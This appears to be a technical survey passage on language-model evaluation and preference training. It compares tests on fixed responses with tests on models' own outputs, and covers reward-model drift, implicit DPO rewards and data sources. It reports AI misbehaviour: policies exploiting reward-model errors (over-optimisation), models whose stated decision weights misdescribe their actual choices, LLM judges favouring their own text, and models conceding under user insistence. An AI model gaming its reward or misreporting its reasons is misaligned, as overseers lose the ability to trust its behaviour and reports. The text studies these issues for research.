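Developers also use fixed responses to evaluate models they do not intend to train further. They usually want to know how a model will behave when it writes its own responses, such as how often it will give dangerous advice. A dataset of responses written by others contains no direct evidence of this, so any conclusion needs a link between how the model does on those responses and what it writes itself.

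### Risk on a dataset and risk in use

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, puts the problem in mathematical terms. Let a loss $\ell(x, y)$ measure how bad a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is, from 0 for a harmless response to $L$ for the worst. If $\pi$ is the model and $\mu$ the source of the fixed responses, the two risks are

$$R_{\text{own}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\ell(x, y)\big], \qquad R_{\text{fixed}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\ell(x, y)\big].$$

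Both risks are averages over the same prompts, so only the responses can make them differ. Razeghi proves that the gap between them is at most $2L$ times the total variation distance between the two distributions.

This limit is twice as large as it needs to be. Subtracting $L/2$ from every loss changes both risks equally and leaves the gap as it was, but no loss is then further than $L/2$ from zero. Applying the same theorem to the shifted loss gives

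$$|R_{\text{own}} - R_{\text{fixed}}| \le L \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\pi, \mu).$$

No smaller limit would hold for every loss. If the loss is $L$ for exactly those responses that the model is more likely to write than the source is, and 0 for all others, the gap equals the limit. The factor of 2 is necessary only for losses that can range from $-L$ to $L$.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, so that both risks are rates of harm, and that 2% of the fixed responses are harmful. If the distance is 0.05, at most 7% of the model's own responses are harmful, but at a distance of 0.98 the limit rises to 100%. The distance is often near 1 for long texts, and the bound then allows any gap between the two rates. The actual gap could still be zero, because a model that reworded every response in the dataset could be at a distance near 1 and have the same rate of harm.

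Razeghi's fixed-response risk also has the same value for every model, because neither the responses nor their losses depend on the model under test. Real tests on fixed pairs give different models different scores because they use the probabilities each model assigns to the responses. These scores measure how well a model separates good responses from bad ones, but the bound does not connect that ability to the quality of what the model writes.

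### Behaviour that no fixed pair contains

Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete the old project files without saying which ones are old. In the test pair, the chosen response deletes everything older than a year and the rejected one deletes the whole folder. One model has a 90% chance of asking the user which files to delete, and another would never ask. If both give the chosen response nine times the probability of the rejected one, they get the same score.

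Including a clarifying question in the pair would help only a little. The test would show how probable one wording of the question is compared with one alternative, but the rate at which the model asks is the total probability of all the wordings it might use. The same holds for refusals. Razeghi considers these choices central to alignment because principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm often conflict, and a model resolves the conflict by answering, asking, refusing or offering something more limited.

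In a conversation, every prompt after the first turn includes the model's own earlier replies, so a fixed dataset differs from the model's own conversations in its prompts as well as its responses. The bound no longer applies, because it assumes that both risks use the same prompts. A model that concedes a little more each time a user insists may look sound on every isolated exchange in a dataset.

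### Whether models endorse what they write

Tests on fixed responses would be a better guide to a model's own behaviour if the model reliably wrote the answers it rates highly. Researchers check this by having the same model answer a question (as the generator) and then judge the answer (as the validator). For example, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) report in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered "15" to 7 + 8 but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

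If a test only counted how often a model approves its own answers, a model that approves everything would get a perfect score. Li and colleagues therefore ask the model at random for a correct or an incorrect answer, and count it as consistent if it approves the answers it was asked to get right and rejects those it was asked to get wrong. On other tasks, they show the model its own text and an alternative in random order, and ask which fits the instruction better. Guessing would score about 50% on either test.

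On average, GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time, GPT-3.5 79.1% and the open model Alpaca-30B 59.9%. GPT-4's consistency ranged from 95.3% on factual questions to 52.0% on a task where it had to stay in character despite a conflicting request. When a model is inconsistent, it may have misjudged its answer or failed to write an incorrect answer when asked for one, and the inconsistency does not show which.

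This method covers only answers that the model writes, whereas a test on fixed responses also includes answers it would rarely write. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's roles as generator and validator over a whole set of candidate answers. The generator's score is the log-odds of the answer's first token after a prompt such as "A poodle is a kind of". The validator's score is the log-odds of "yes" against "no" when the model is asked whether the answer is true. Gemma-2-2B answered "yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but was unlikely to continue the first prompt with "mammal". For olives, "fruit" was its most likely continuation, yet it answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

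For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation between the two scores was 0.76 for categories like these and 0.58 for synonyms in context. Much of this correlation arises because both scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Among correct answers alone, the correlations fell to 0.55 and 0.33, and they were 0.19 for trivia questions and 0.06 for predicting the last word of a passage.

A weak correlation among correct answers isn't necessarily a fault. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) explains that when a question has many correct answers, a generator has to divide its probability among them, while a validator can fully approve each one. For example, there are seven noble gases, so a model asked to name one can't give every one of them a probability above one seventh, and different spellings divide the probability further. So a low probability for a response doesn't mean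 the model would rate it as incorrect.

Training can make the scores agree, but it sometimes makes the generator much worse at ranking correct answers. Rodriguez and colleagues trained models to rank answers in the same order in both roles, which raised the correlation between the scores for correct trivia answers from 0.19 to 0.57 in Gemma-2-2B. But a measure of how highly the generator ranked the correct answer fell from 52.8 to 9.6, where 100 is perfect. The two Llama models in the study, also small, lost little generator accuracy on this task.

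Much larger models are still inconsistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. They adjusted agreement for chance, so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no test, 90% raw agreement becomes 0.8. When models wrote an example of a concept and then judged whether it fit the concept, agreement averaged 0.89. In another test, models rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answered it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31 on this test and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13.

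Mancoridis and Hitzig also measured how often each model repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of them, even after an adjustment for medical knowledge. The comparison covered only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on it. The tests also do not fully rule out that a general tendency to say yes contributed to both results. Still, a model's approval of its own answer is poor evidence that the answer is right.

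### Choosing an answer and writing one

The most direct check is to run the same test in both forms. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) did this for misgendering, measuring whether a model uses the pronouns that a text gives for a person. In the probability form, the model receives a sentence with a gap, and the test selects the pronoun that makes the sentence most probable. In the written form, the model continues the text, and a program checks the first pronoun the model writes. The study covered six open models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families, with 7 to 141 billion parameters.

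The two forms gave conflicting results on 20.2% of test items. On one dataset of fixed sentences, the correlation between them was close to zero for every model and pronoun, ranging from −0.05 to 0.18. On a dataset that Subramonian and colleagues built from the models' own continuations, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. They conclude that the models were unlikely to write the fixed sentences, which makes those sentences a poor guide to what the models write.

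Two features of the study weaken this comparison. On the fixed sentences, most results were correct in both forms, which leaves little variation to correlate. When a sentence comes from the model's own continuation, both forms concern the same pronoun in the same place, so they should agree. The correlation was still well below 1 for these sentences, which suggests that choosing the most probable pronoun for a finished sentence differs from writing a pronoun without knowing how the sentence will end.

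The team also read 2,400 continuations and found behaviour that neither automatic test detects. Models often avoided pronouns by repeating a name or occupation. Some emphatically called a person a girl although the text gave the pronouns "he/him/his".

Tests of knowledge have similar problems. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), models can often pick the right answer on popular multiple-choice benchmarks without seeing the question, because the options give it away. When models instead wrote their own answers and another model compared each one with a reference answer, the rankings of several models changed significantly.

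Scores based on log-probability also depend on wording, because the program scores one particular wording of each answer. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) isolates this effect by training models on the same knowledge in different words or languages, so that any difference in their scores comes from the measurement. The paper points out that written answers have a related problem if the program accepts only exact matches, since it rejects correct answers whose wording is not on its list. Letting the model write therefore improves a test only if the grading can recognise correct answers in different wordings.

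### Stated preferences and behaviour

In another test on fixed options, researchers ask models which of two outcomes they prefer. Several recent studies check whether the answers predict what the models do.

Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries or competing policies, and fitted a ranking for each model. The rankings were coherent enough to predict 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a fictional competition. The researchers told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won, and varied whether the model had ranked that outcome high or low. Three language models then compared the text written for a high-ranked outcome with the text written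 for a low-ranked one, without seeing the promise of funding.

Texts written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of decided comparisons (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the preferences had no detectable effect. The setup could detect changes in quality, because telling the models how important it was to do well produced texts that won 76.8% of the time. The models also took the promised consequences into account. When the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, their texts won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts written with no sponsor. So a model's consistent choices between described outcomes did not show that those outcomes would motivate it, at least in single pieces of writing.

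Other behaviour may depend more on such preferences. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models persisted for longer or shorter in an agentic task depending on who would receive the resulting donation. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice on donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

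Models may also misdescribe the trade-offs in their decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout medical cases in which they could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The models also estimated the probability of illness in each case. The team used the decisions and estimates to calculate how heavily each model seemed to weigh a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral, and separately asked the models to state these weights.

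| Model | Decisions that fit the stated weights | Decisions that fit the inferred weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The inferred weights have an advantage over the stated weights because the team tested them on the same decisions it had used to derive them. Some models also deferred almost every case in some settings, which makes their decisions easy to fit. But even without comparing the two, the stated weights fitted poorly, and for two of the four models they fitted fewer than half of the decisions.

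The measured gap between a model's stated preferences and its choices depends heavily on which answers the test allows. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) had 24 models compare 16 values in the abstract, then choose between actions in written dilemmas where those values conflicted. When the models had to pick a side both times, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions also allowed "equal preference" or "depends", which removed weak preferences from the ranking. When the dilemmas allowed these answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they seldom chose an action. A single correlation therefore cannot show how far a model's behaviour departs from its stated values.

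Choosing an action in a written dilemma also differs from taking it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, criticise earlier tests for overlooking this, and made 20 models perform whichever task they chose. In one experiment, they let models write about anything they liked, then constructed questions whose ideal answers would resemble those texts. Nearly every model preferred answering these questions to real ones from Quora, often by a wide margin. Here, choices between given options matched what the models wrote freely. However, the constructed questions were few and came from a language model. The models in this study also preferred well-written questions, so style may explain part of the result.

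### When the judge is a language model

If a model writes its own responses, a judge has to grade them. Win rates usually come from judges that are language models, and these tend to favour responses they wrote themselves.

One explanation is familiarity. A model's own text normally has low perplexity under that model, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes work by Wataoka and colleagues suggesting that judges favour low-perplexity text, whoever wrote it. *Play Favorites* (2025) cites a similar finding by Stureborg and colleagues. A model may learn to associate predictable text with quality because fluent, conventional and correct writing is often predictable. This association becomes a bias when a judge scores a familiar response above an equally good one in an unfamiliar style. Two equally good policies could then have different win rates because one writes more like the judge.

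A judge may also prefer its own responses because they are better. Researchers separate the two causes in several ways. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a reference score, which stands in for true quality, from the score the judge gives its own response. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that use tasks with checkable answers, where a judge that prefers its own wrong answer is clearly biased. In the paper's own experiments, no judge scores its own responses, so only a preference for models from the same family could remain.

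*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether judges favour their own responses because those responses are more familiar to them. For each of nine open models acting as judges, it sorted all responses by perplexity under that judge and examined the quarter with the lowest perplexity. If familiarity were the whole cause, the judges would not have favoured their own responses within this quarter. On medical questions the preference almost disappeared, with a ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no preference. On programming problems the ratio was still 1.48. Comparisons at higher perplexities were unreliable because few of the judges' own responses had high perplexity.

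Whether the judge recognises a response as its own also seems to matter. In the same paper, the ratio on programming problems was 1.88 for responses that the judge identified as its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed writing style by having ten models select story constraints from a shared list and then judge the selections. Without labels, the models did not favour their own selections. Scores rose when a label attributed a selection to the judge and fell when it attributed the selection to another model, whether or not the label was true. Hiding the author's name is therefore worthwhile, but the judge may still recognise its own work in ordinary text by the style.

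These biases can distort a test on a model's own responses as badly as unfamiliar text distorts a test on fixed ones. Researchers can reduce this risk by using a judge from a different model family, checking it against human ratings, and scoring factual tasks automatically.

### What fixed responses are good for

Scoring fixed responses takes little computation. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) notes that a model can compute the probability of a given answer in one pass, while writing an answer takes one step per token. Comparing two finished responses of 300 tokens therefore takes two passes, but writing one response of that length takes 300 steps, and someone must then grade it. The results are also easy to repeat because they don't depend on random sampling. In the study of misgendering, by contrast, the same model given the same text five times sometimes used the right pronoun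 and sometimes did not.

Fixed datasets are also useful for testing how models handle rare harms. If a model gives a certain kind of dangerous advice once in 100,000 responses, a tester needs about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A fixed dataset can include such advice and test whether the model recognises it as dangerous. That ability matters if the model will screen other systems' output or serve as a reward model, but the test does not show how often the model would give the advice itself.

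Because every model is tested on the same texts, fixed responses also allow comparisons over time and between developers. But a model trained on GPT-4's writing has an advantage when GPT-4 wrote the better responses, so a small difference in scores may reflect familiarity with GPT-4's style.

A test on fixed responses can predict a model's behaviour exactly if the options include everything the model can write. For example, if a content filter can output only "allow" or "block", the probabilities of those two words in the test are the rates at which it will output them in deployment, provided the prompts and sampling settings are the same. Prediction is harder for a model that writes freely, because the test leaves out most of the responses it could give.

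Subramonian and colleagues recommend choosing the form of a test to match how people will use the model. The table applies that advice to some common questions.

| Question | Suitable test | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model give a better text a higher probability than a worse one? | Fixed pairs, scored by probability | Length and wording affect the score |
| Does it recognise a rare kind of harm? | Fixed examples that the model has to judge | Recognition does not imply avoidance |
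| How often does it refuse or ask for clarification? | Many samples of its own responses | Rare behaviour needs very large samples |
| Does it hold its position when a user insists? | Whole conversations with its own replies | The simulated user must be realistic |
| Does it write better responses than another model? | Responses from both, compared by a judge | The judge may favour a familiar style |
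| Does it act on a preference it states? | A task in which it has to act | One task may not represent others |

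## When the reward model was trained on other models' responses

In online training, the policy generates the responses it learns from, but the reward model that scores them has usually been trained on a fixed set of labelled pairs. Part of the mismatch therefore remains, because the reward model scores responses that may differ from those it was trained on.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes this as a difference between two distributions, one that supplies the reward model's training data and one that the current policy produces. The coverage ratio $C$, which compares the policy $\pi$ with the source $\mu$ of the labelled responses, limits how much the difference can matter. If $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $r^*$ the true reward, and the prompts are the same, then

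$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big] \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big].$$

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reward model is typically off by 0.1 on its training distribution, a mean squared error of 0.01. If the policy writes some responses 50 times as often as the source did, the mean squared error on its responses could reach 0.5, a typical error of 0.7. $C$ starts at 1 and grows during training if the policy's starting version wrote the labelled responses, but it may be enormous from the start if other models wrote them.

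### Over-optimisation

Tang and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy in their online runs. At each stage of training, they checked how often the small preference model agreed with the "golden" model, their stand-in for human judges, on pairs of responses that the policy generated. Agreement fell as training went on, which they attribute to the policy's drift away from the fixed pairs the small model was trained on.

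The reward model still remained much more accurate than the policies' implicit rewards, which Tang and colleagues used to classify the same pairs. Drift may not be the only reason its accuracy fell. As a policy improves, its two responses to a prompt may become more similar in quality, which makes them harder to rank even for a judge familiar with the policy's style.

The errors matter because training pushes the policy towards responses that score highly, including those the reward model overrates. Suppose every response in the labelled data has fewer than 300 words, and the longer response in each pair is usually better. The reward model learns to favour length. If people's satisfaction peaks at 400 words, the policy improves by writing more until it reaches that length, then gets worse while its score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law,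 which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Tang and colleagues think the preference model's falling accuracy partly explains why win rates in their online runs rose and then fell.

The KL penalty protects less against this if other models wrote the labelled responses, because the reference model's own writing may already be unlike the text the reward model was trained on.

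### Separate reward models and implicit rewards

A policy trained with DPO can also score responses through its implicit reward. Some developers use it to label the policy's new responses for another round of DPO, which saves training a separate reward model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) tested how well implicit rewards and separately trained reward models score unfamiliar data.

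Lin and colleagues trained separate reward models and implicit ones from the same three models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena data. On new pairs from the training dataset, the separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons, nearly a tie. On pairs from five other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. The implicit reward's accuracy fell by 3% on average on unfamiliar data, and by 7% at most.

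Those datasets differ in both prompts and responses. To change only the responses, the team kept UltraFeedback's validation prompts, had two versions of Llama 3 8B answer them, and had GPT-4 label the new pairs. The implicit reward of a Gemma-2B model trained on UltraFeedback again did worse than the separate reward model.

The difference in ranking accuracy also showed up in the policy's responses. After one round of DPO, Gemma-2B had a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Two further rounds on its own responses raised this to 13.9% when the separate reward model ranked them, and to 11.1% when the implicit reward did. A few points of ranking accuracy apparently accounted for most of the gain, though this was one small model with low win rates.

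### Why wording affects the implicit reward more

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to how each scorer computes its reward. A separate reward model takes the hidden vector $h$ that the network computes for the whole response and multiplies it by a learned vector. If training changes only that learned vector, a step on one pair changes the reward of any other response by an amount proportional to

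$$\langle h,\; h_w - h_l \rangle,$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ belong to the chosen and rejected responses. Hidden vectors tend to reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response should gain reward too, even if it shares no words with the original.

The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. In the simplest case, every response is a single token and training adjusts only the token vectors. A DPO step then changes only the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. The relative odds of two tokens that never appeared in training stay the same, so their implicit rewards remain equal and cannot be used to rank them. In longer responses the effect can even be reversed, because raising the probability of one word may lower the probability of another that would fit equally well in the same place.

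Razin and colleagues showed this reversal with prompts that asked models whether they agreed with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that expressed agreement and four rejected ones that expressed disagreement, and trained both kinds of scorer using four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models were still always right, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, far below chance.

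Ordinary preference data gave less extreme results. The next table shows averages over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions.

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
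| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Separate reward models also do almost nine points worse on paraphrased and translated responses. And when models trained on general chat were tested on mathematics and code, the implicit reward did ten points better than the separate model, which Razin and colleagues do not explain. So the separate model has the advantage mainly when a policy's responses express familiar content in new words, which is common when the labelled responses came from other models.

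Razin and colleagues prove that DPO can teach a model to recognise good responses without teaching it to write them. This contradicts another explanation for weak implicit rewards, that DPO has to teach the model to do both. The implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ without the total probability of correct answers growing by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 148 when $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. With those values, a model that initially writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts could learn to recognise correct answers perfectly and still write one only about once in seven billion.

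They confirmed this with a puzzle in which the model must find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a route is much easier than finding one. A 1-billion-parameter model could not write a single valid route, but its implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. The difficulty of writing may still explain why policies trained with DPO write worse than those trained with RLHF, as Swamy and colleagues argue, but it does not explain why the implicit rewards of DPO policies rank responses less accurately.

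### Benchmark scores and the policy's results

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark of fixed responses, which can mislead them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder successor to RewardBench and tests how well scores on it predict a reward model's performance in two uses. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one correct and three incorrect responses, drawn from a varied pool of models, so random guessing scores about 25%.

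One use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, where a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. The team took a version of Tülu 3 8B trained only with supervised fine-tuning and had it write 16 responses to each prompt from a range of standard tests. Each of 113 reward models then picked one response per prompt. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of their choices.

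The other use is reinforcement learning. The team used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The two result columns below show averages over different tests, so only figures within a column are comparable.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
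| Nine built on Tülu, with Tülu's preference data | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tülu, with only other preference data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three built on Tülu, deliberately poor | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among the Tülu model's responses, but training with them barely improved the Tülu model. The preference data cannot explain this. One of the three Llama-based reward models was trained only on Tülu's preference data and led to a score of 56.4, while Tülu-based reward models trained on the same data led to at least 59.5. The two families are also closely related, since Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained model and differ only in later training.

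The contrast with best-of-16 selection suggests that the problem arises once training changes the policy. Picking the best of 16 responses shifts the output distribution by at most 1.8 nats of KL divergence, and the starting model still writes every candidate. PPO can shift the distribution much further and exploit the reward model's errors on responses that never show up among 16 ordinary samples. Malik and colleagues found that the gap persisted with a weaker KL penalty, but they did not test why a shared lineage helps, and three Llama-based models are a small sample.

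Reward models also slightly favor text from their own base model, much as prompted judges do. When ranking eight models' responses to 977 prompts, reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tülu each ranked their own family's responses higher than the other reward models did.

The two reward models in the table's second row shared the policy's lineage but were trained on different preference pairs, and they too gave weaker results. Malik and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar prompts. But Tülu's preference data also include responses from the model that PPO then trained, so unfamiliar responses may have contributed. The researchers recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

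### Refreshing the reward model

The direct remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's latest responses and update the reward model, as Bai and colleagues did each week. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared several schedules for doing this, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

In the offline version, the reward model learned from pairs of responses from the starting policy, then stayed fixed while the policy trained against it. The periodic version collected 25,600 labels at a time on responses from the latest policy, then retrained the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the data gathered so far. The online version updated both after every 64 labels. The periodic and online versions needed far fewer labels than the offline version to reach the same win rate. Shorter intervals improve periodic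 retraining but require more full training runs, which the online version avoids.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the best version matched the result of offline training with 200,000. It combined online updates with a way of choosing informative pairs, so the tenfold reduction in labels reflects both changes. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and 100 small additional networks estimated which response in each pair would win. The judge then labelled the pair on which the networks disagreed most. This judge was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the experiment does not show how well the method works with human labels. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, which extrapolates well beyond their data.

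Other methods try to avoid new labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden vectors and trains only a small component to use them, which takes little enough compute to repeat in every round. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also keeps updating its model, which scores written critiques, by recalibrating it on part of the data before it scores the rest.

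In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) let the reward model learn from its own scores. Their method, SAVE, adds a component that predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. SAVE labels responses that score well above this prediction as good and those well below it as bad, then trains the reward model to separate them further. It initially leaves out responses that score close to the prediction because their labels are the least reliable.

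With a 3-billion-parameter reward model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, SAVE raised the average over six reward model benchmarks from 76.0 to 77.3. More training on fixed pairs gave 76.4, and SAVE with a frozen policy gave 76.5. Much of the small gain therefore depended on responses from a policy that was still learning. A simpler version that paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest gave 76.1, and one that replaced the learned prediction with the plain average of the scores gave 68.6.

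These benchmarks consist of other models' responses, so they are weak evidence of the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own. The policy's win rate is better evidence. On AlpacaEval 2, it was 51.7% for the policy trained with the original reward model and 54.2% for a fresh policy trained with the improved one. Wang and colleagues note that the method requires extra computation, that their models were small and that the judges were language models. SAVE also relies on the reward model's own scores to label responses, so if the model confidently overrates a certain kind of response, SAVE will label that response as good and reinforce an error that a new human label could correct.

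## Self-generated and borrowed pairs compared on usefulness and reasoning

Anyone can download borrowed preference pairs, but generating pairs from the model itself takes computation, and someone then has to label them. Several studies have trained the same model on both kinds to find out whether the extra work makes the model more useful or better at reasoning. Their results conflict, partly because self-generated and borrowed responses usually differ in quality as well as in source.

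### Mathematics with four combinations of authors

In 2024 most of the evidence favoured self-generated pairs. Tang and colleagues found an advantage for online training, and Tajwar and colleagues concluded that preference training should use the policy's own responses even when they are mediocre. But Li and Khashabi (2025) object in *SIMPLEMIX* that Tajwar and colleagues worked in a controlled setting unlike ordinary chatbot training.

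Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, varied the sources of the chosen and rejected responses separately. They trained two sizes of Baichuan2, a Chinese and English model, on problems from the MATH dataset. For the self-generated responses, the policy wrote eight solutions per problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst using the reference solution. Excluding problems where all eight were good or all were bad left 5,826 pairs. The borrowed chosen responses were the dataset's reference solutions, and the borrowed rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B. GPT-4 then graded the trained models' answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with full marks, averaged over MATH and a Chinese test.

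| Chosen response | Rejected response | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Self-generated | Self-generated | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Reference solution | Self-generated | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Self-generated | Qwen | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Reference solution | Qwen | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Self-generated pairs raised the smaller model's score by 4.9 points, while borrowed pairs lowered it by 5.4. The correctness of the chosen responses cannot explain this gap, because the borrowed ones are reference solutions, which are correct. Most of the gap came from the rejected responses. Replacing the model's own rejected responses with Qwen's lowered the score by 8.8 points when the chosen responses were self-generated and by 6.0 points when they were reference solutions.

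For the larger model, borrowed pairs did almost as well as self-generated ones, and only the mixed pairs failed to help. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that any borrowed text does harm. It also doesn't fit the suspicion that models merely learn to tell authors apart, since knowing the author is enough to tell which response is labelled as preferred in both the fully borrowed and the mixed pairs.

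Yan and colleagues attribute the harm to the DPO gradient. For a rejected response with probability $\pi_l$, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to that probability is $\beta\lambda/\pi_l$, which can grow without limit as $\pi_l$ approaches zero. A borrowed rejected response starts out unlikely, so on their account its probability collapses early, and DPO can then no longer improve the chosen response. But this growth appears only when the derivative is taken with respect to probability, since the gradient with respect to log-probability has the same size for both responses. The squeezing effect better explains why making unlikely responses even less likely could do harm.

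### The same dataset helps one model and not another

In the training experiments in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, every model used the same UltraFeedback prompts, and PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled all the pairs. The borrowed pairs came from UltraFeedback and were relabelled. For the self-generated pairs, the current policy wrote two responses to each prompt. Each model had two rounds of DPO, in every order of the two sources. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 judge compares the model's answers with those of GPT-4.

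| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Borrowed | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Self-generated | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Borrowed, then borrowed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Borrowed, then self-generated | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Self-generated, then borrowed | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Self-generated twice | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

After one round, Llama gained 9.45 points when trained on its own pairs and 3.14 when trained on borrowed ones. Zephyr gained 5.58 points from its own pairs and 12.65 from borrowed ones. Phi-2 barely changed with borrowed pairs and got worse with its own. After Zephyr had trained on borrowed pairs, training on its own pairs added another 12.5 points, while training on more borrowed pairs added only 3.0.

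The paper explains this with two stages of training. At first, a model has learned little about the labeller's preferences and rarely writes a response that would score well, so it learns more from other models' varied responses. Later, it can write good responses itself and benefits from comparing them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through preference training at Meta, while Zephyr and Phi-2 had only learned to imitate example conversations.

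The paper proposes a low-compute test to find out which stage a model is in. For 2,000 prompts, PairRM compares two of the policy's responses with two borrowed ones. If the policy's responses win more than half of the comparisons, the developer should train on self-generated pairs. Llama's responses initially won 62%, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. With two more models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the experiments covered 15 starting points, and the test identified the better source for 14 of them.

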